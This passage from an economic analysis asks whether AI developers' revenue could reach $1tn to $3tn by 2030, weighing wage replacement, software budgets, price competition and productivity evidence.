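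A ratio of AI revenue to GDP also exaggerates the developers' own size. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and about 8% on partners' commissions, so its own value added was at most 34% of revenue. If developers with $1tn of revenue spent the same shares, they would add at most $340bn, or 1% of US GDP instead of 3%. Much of the rest would be value added by cloud companies and chip makers, some of them in Taiwan or South Korea.

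Gross output, the total sales of all firms, is a fairer comparison for revenue than GDP. US gross output is about $60tn, roughly 1.75 times GDP. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) measure AI developers this way in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and find that these companies already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output.

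Official statistics don't yet definitively measure how much AI adds to the economy. The US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*). Its effects are spread across existing categories such as software, research, chips and the supplies that businesses buy from each other (New Space Economy, 2026).

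### Whose money it would be

Customers can pay for AI with money they now spend on wages or other technology, or with income that AI helps them earn.

Technology budgets are the quickest source of revenue for AI developers, because a company can cancel one subscription and start another within the year. But even if AI developers took a quarter of the world's software spending, they would get only about $350bn. Other software companies would lose the same amount, and the economy would be no larger.

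Wages are a much bigger pool. The revenue AI could earn from doing knowledge work is

revenue = total wages × share of the work AI does × price of AI as a share of the wages

| Share of knowledge work that AI does | Customers pay 50 cents per dollar of wages | 25 cents | 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0tn | $0.5tn | $0.2tn |
| 10% | $2.0tn | $1.0tn | $0.4tn |
| 30% | $6.0tn | $3.0tn | $1.2tn |

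The table uses Anthropic's figure of $40tn for the total wages of knowledge workers, which looks high. Patel put the pay of all the world's workers at around $50tn, and the total is about $60tn if workers receive about half of world GDP. Knowledge workers earn more than others, but they are a minority of the workforce, and they can earn two-thirds or more of all pay only if the term is defined broadly. If their wages total $20tn instead, every figure in the table halves.

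If customers pay 25 cents for AI to do work that would cost a dollar in wages, $3tn of sales would mean AI doing 30% of the world's knowledge work within about four years. Their current spending of $200bn would correspond to 2%. Some of this spending doesn't replace workers, since many people use AI to do more work in the same hours, but their employers still have to get enough value to justify paying for it. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing quickly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that effects on jobs have been small and mixed. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but thousands of companies would have to reorganise their work before the revenue could arrive.

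Extra output is the hardest source to estimate. According to the think tank ITIF (2025), US output per hour worked grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6% a year since. If AI brought back the older rate from 2027, US output in 2030 would be about 2.8% higher, or roughly $950bn a year. Even with that much success, developers would need to collect all of the extra output to earn roughly $1tn. Extra output in other countries would help, but no supplier collects all the value its customers gain.

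Some of AI's benefits may never become revenue for its developers. Amodei told Patel, for example, that if AI cured diseases, he didn't know how the drug company and the AI company would split the money, and he expected patients to gain the most.

### Whether developers could keep the money

If developers compete hard, customers may get AI's benefits at low prices. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. If developers passed all of that gain on to customers, the price of the same piece of work would fall by two-thirds a year. The two developers' sales would have to grow 66% a year to reach $1tn by the end of 2030. With prices falling that fast, customers would have to buy five times as much work each year as the year before, or about 600 times as much after four years. Reaching $3tn would require nearly 1,900 times as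 much.

Supply might keep up with that. Amodei says the industry's computing capacity triples each year, and if it also ran three times as efficiently, it could do nine times the work. It is less clear that customers have 600 times as much work for it to do.

Developers slow the fall in prices by releasing better models, which customers will pay more for than old ones. This has worked so far, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. But it works only while a developer stays ahead. According to 鲍, OpenAI has already made large price cuts to compete with Anthropic and with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of Americans who use AI chose open models in a March 2026 poll, but that these models have become much more popular on platforms where technically skilled customers shop for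 low prices.

Amodei expects profits to survive, because so few companies can afford to build frontier models. He compares the industry with cloud computing, which has three or four large suppliers with moderate profits, and refers to a standard economic model named after Antoine Augustin Cournot. In that model each company decides how much to sell, and with equally efficient companies

(price − cost of serving) ÷ price = 1 ÷ (number of companies × price sensitivity)

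Price sensitivity is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. With three companies, the margin on serving customers is 17% if the sensitivity is 2 and 67% if it is 0.5.

Amodei told Patel that margins above 50% would pay for training. Three identical companies would reach such margins only if demand's sensitivity to price were below about 0.67. At that level, a price cut lowers total revenue because customers buy only a little more. The developers would then need prices not to fall, or customers to want far more AI for other reasons, such as better models. Amodei's answer is that the models aren't identical, so customers who prefer one developer's model for a certain kind of programming won't leave over a small price difference, and margins can be higher than the formula gives. That is reasonable today, but it gets weaker as rivals' models become more alike.

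Judging by earlier technologies, users will probably keep a large part of the gains from AI. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. The companies selling these services still became very rich, so AI developers could earn large revenue even if users gain a lot. But because users may keep so much of the gains, AI could transform the economy while developers fall short of the projections.

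### What AI has done to the economy so far

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that about three-quarters of it went on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. The estimated gain rises to about 0.6% if it includes the extra household spending caused by higher share prices.

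So far AI has mostly raised demand. Companies are buying more chips and buildings, and richer shareholders are spending more, but neither is evidence that AI helps people produce more. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The estimate leaves out productivity, and Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and can understate effects. Data centres may also have crowded out other investment. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

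US productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that he sees the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase", after years in which companies paid to reorganise and got little in return. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) also illustrates how productivity statistics can look worse during a transition even as the technology improves. If this is right, today's weak figures don't rule out strong ones later. But weak early figures are also what we would expect if the technology disappoints, so it is hard to tell which is happening until later results arrive.

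This evidence weighs against the idea that extra output is already paying for AI on a large scale. It doesn't rule out trillions in revenue, because customers can pay for AI by cutting other spending, without raising GDP.

### Why the projections might still come true

Revenue has grown faster than cautious forecasters expected. Amodei's slow path had the industry earning low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028, and it is already close to that in late 2026. Mentat's *The 8x forecast error* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year. Its 2026 revenue will be 11 to 12 times that of 2025, slightly above a plan that had seemed wildly optimistic. But OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was running nearly 20% below its own projections, EconoTimes reported.

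AI's abilities have improved quickly as well. Carollo and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluator METR showing that models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in mathematics, as evidence that AI already speeds up research. If models can do a week of a professional's work with little supervision, employers can use them instead of hiring and pay for them out of wages. Total wages are roughly 30 times the world's software budget, so developers wouldn't need a large share of them to reach trillion-dollar revenue.

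AI could also speed up its own development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress, roughly double the usual pace. Faster progress could bring the capable models earlier than 2028. But it would also make each model outdated sooner, so developers might have to spend the extra revenue on training.

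The projections would be easy to meet if the economy grew much faster. Amodei expects AI to bring growth of 10% to 20% a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions of 30% and even 100% a year from others in the field. If the world economy grew 10% a year from now to 2030 instead of its usual 3% or so, its annual output would be about $40tn higher by then, and $3tn of AI sales would be only 7% of that extra output. The revenue forecast then depends almost entirely on the growth forecast, and no country at the technological frontier has ever grown that fast for long.

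The projections can come true with much less growth than that. The table gives the extra world growth needed each year from 2027 to 2030 if all the revenue came from new output:

| AI revenue in 2030 | Developers receive half of the extra output | Developers receive a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn | 0.4 percentage points a year | 0.8 points |
| $3tn | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

At a quarter, $1tn would require world growth to rise by slightly more than US productivity growth fell after 2007. Revenue of $3tn would require extra growth of slightly more than the 2.3% a year that US productivity growth averaged from 1947 to 2007.

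Economists' estimates vary widely. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year, which is nearly enough for $1tn. MIT's Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, about a twelfth of the yearly pace that $1tn needs. He based this on the tasks AI could do profitably at the time, and models have since improved a great deal. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, shows that economists were still divided in 2026. Some found it hard to see how current models would produce very large gains, while Brynjolfsson expected "massive productivity gains".

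Even optimistic economists don't expect companies to adopt AI immediately. Amodei pointed out to Patel that it took about a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. In a September article on Anthropic's economic scenarios, Fortune (2026) noted that adoption often goes more slowly than people in technology predict.

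If new output comes slowly, developers would have to get most of their first $1tn of annual revenue from existing technology budgets and wages. If they charged 25 cents for each dollar of wages they replaced, earning $1tn from wages alone would mean replacing about $4tn of paid work a year. Customers would save $3tn, but many of the people who lost that work would have less to spend, and some governments would probably tax or restrict AI before it went that far.
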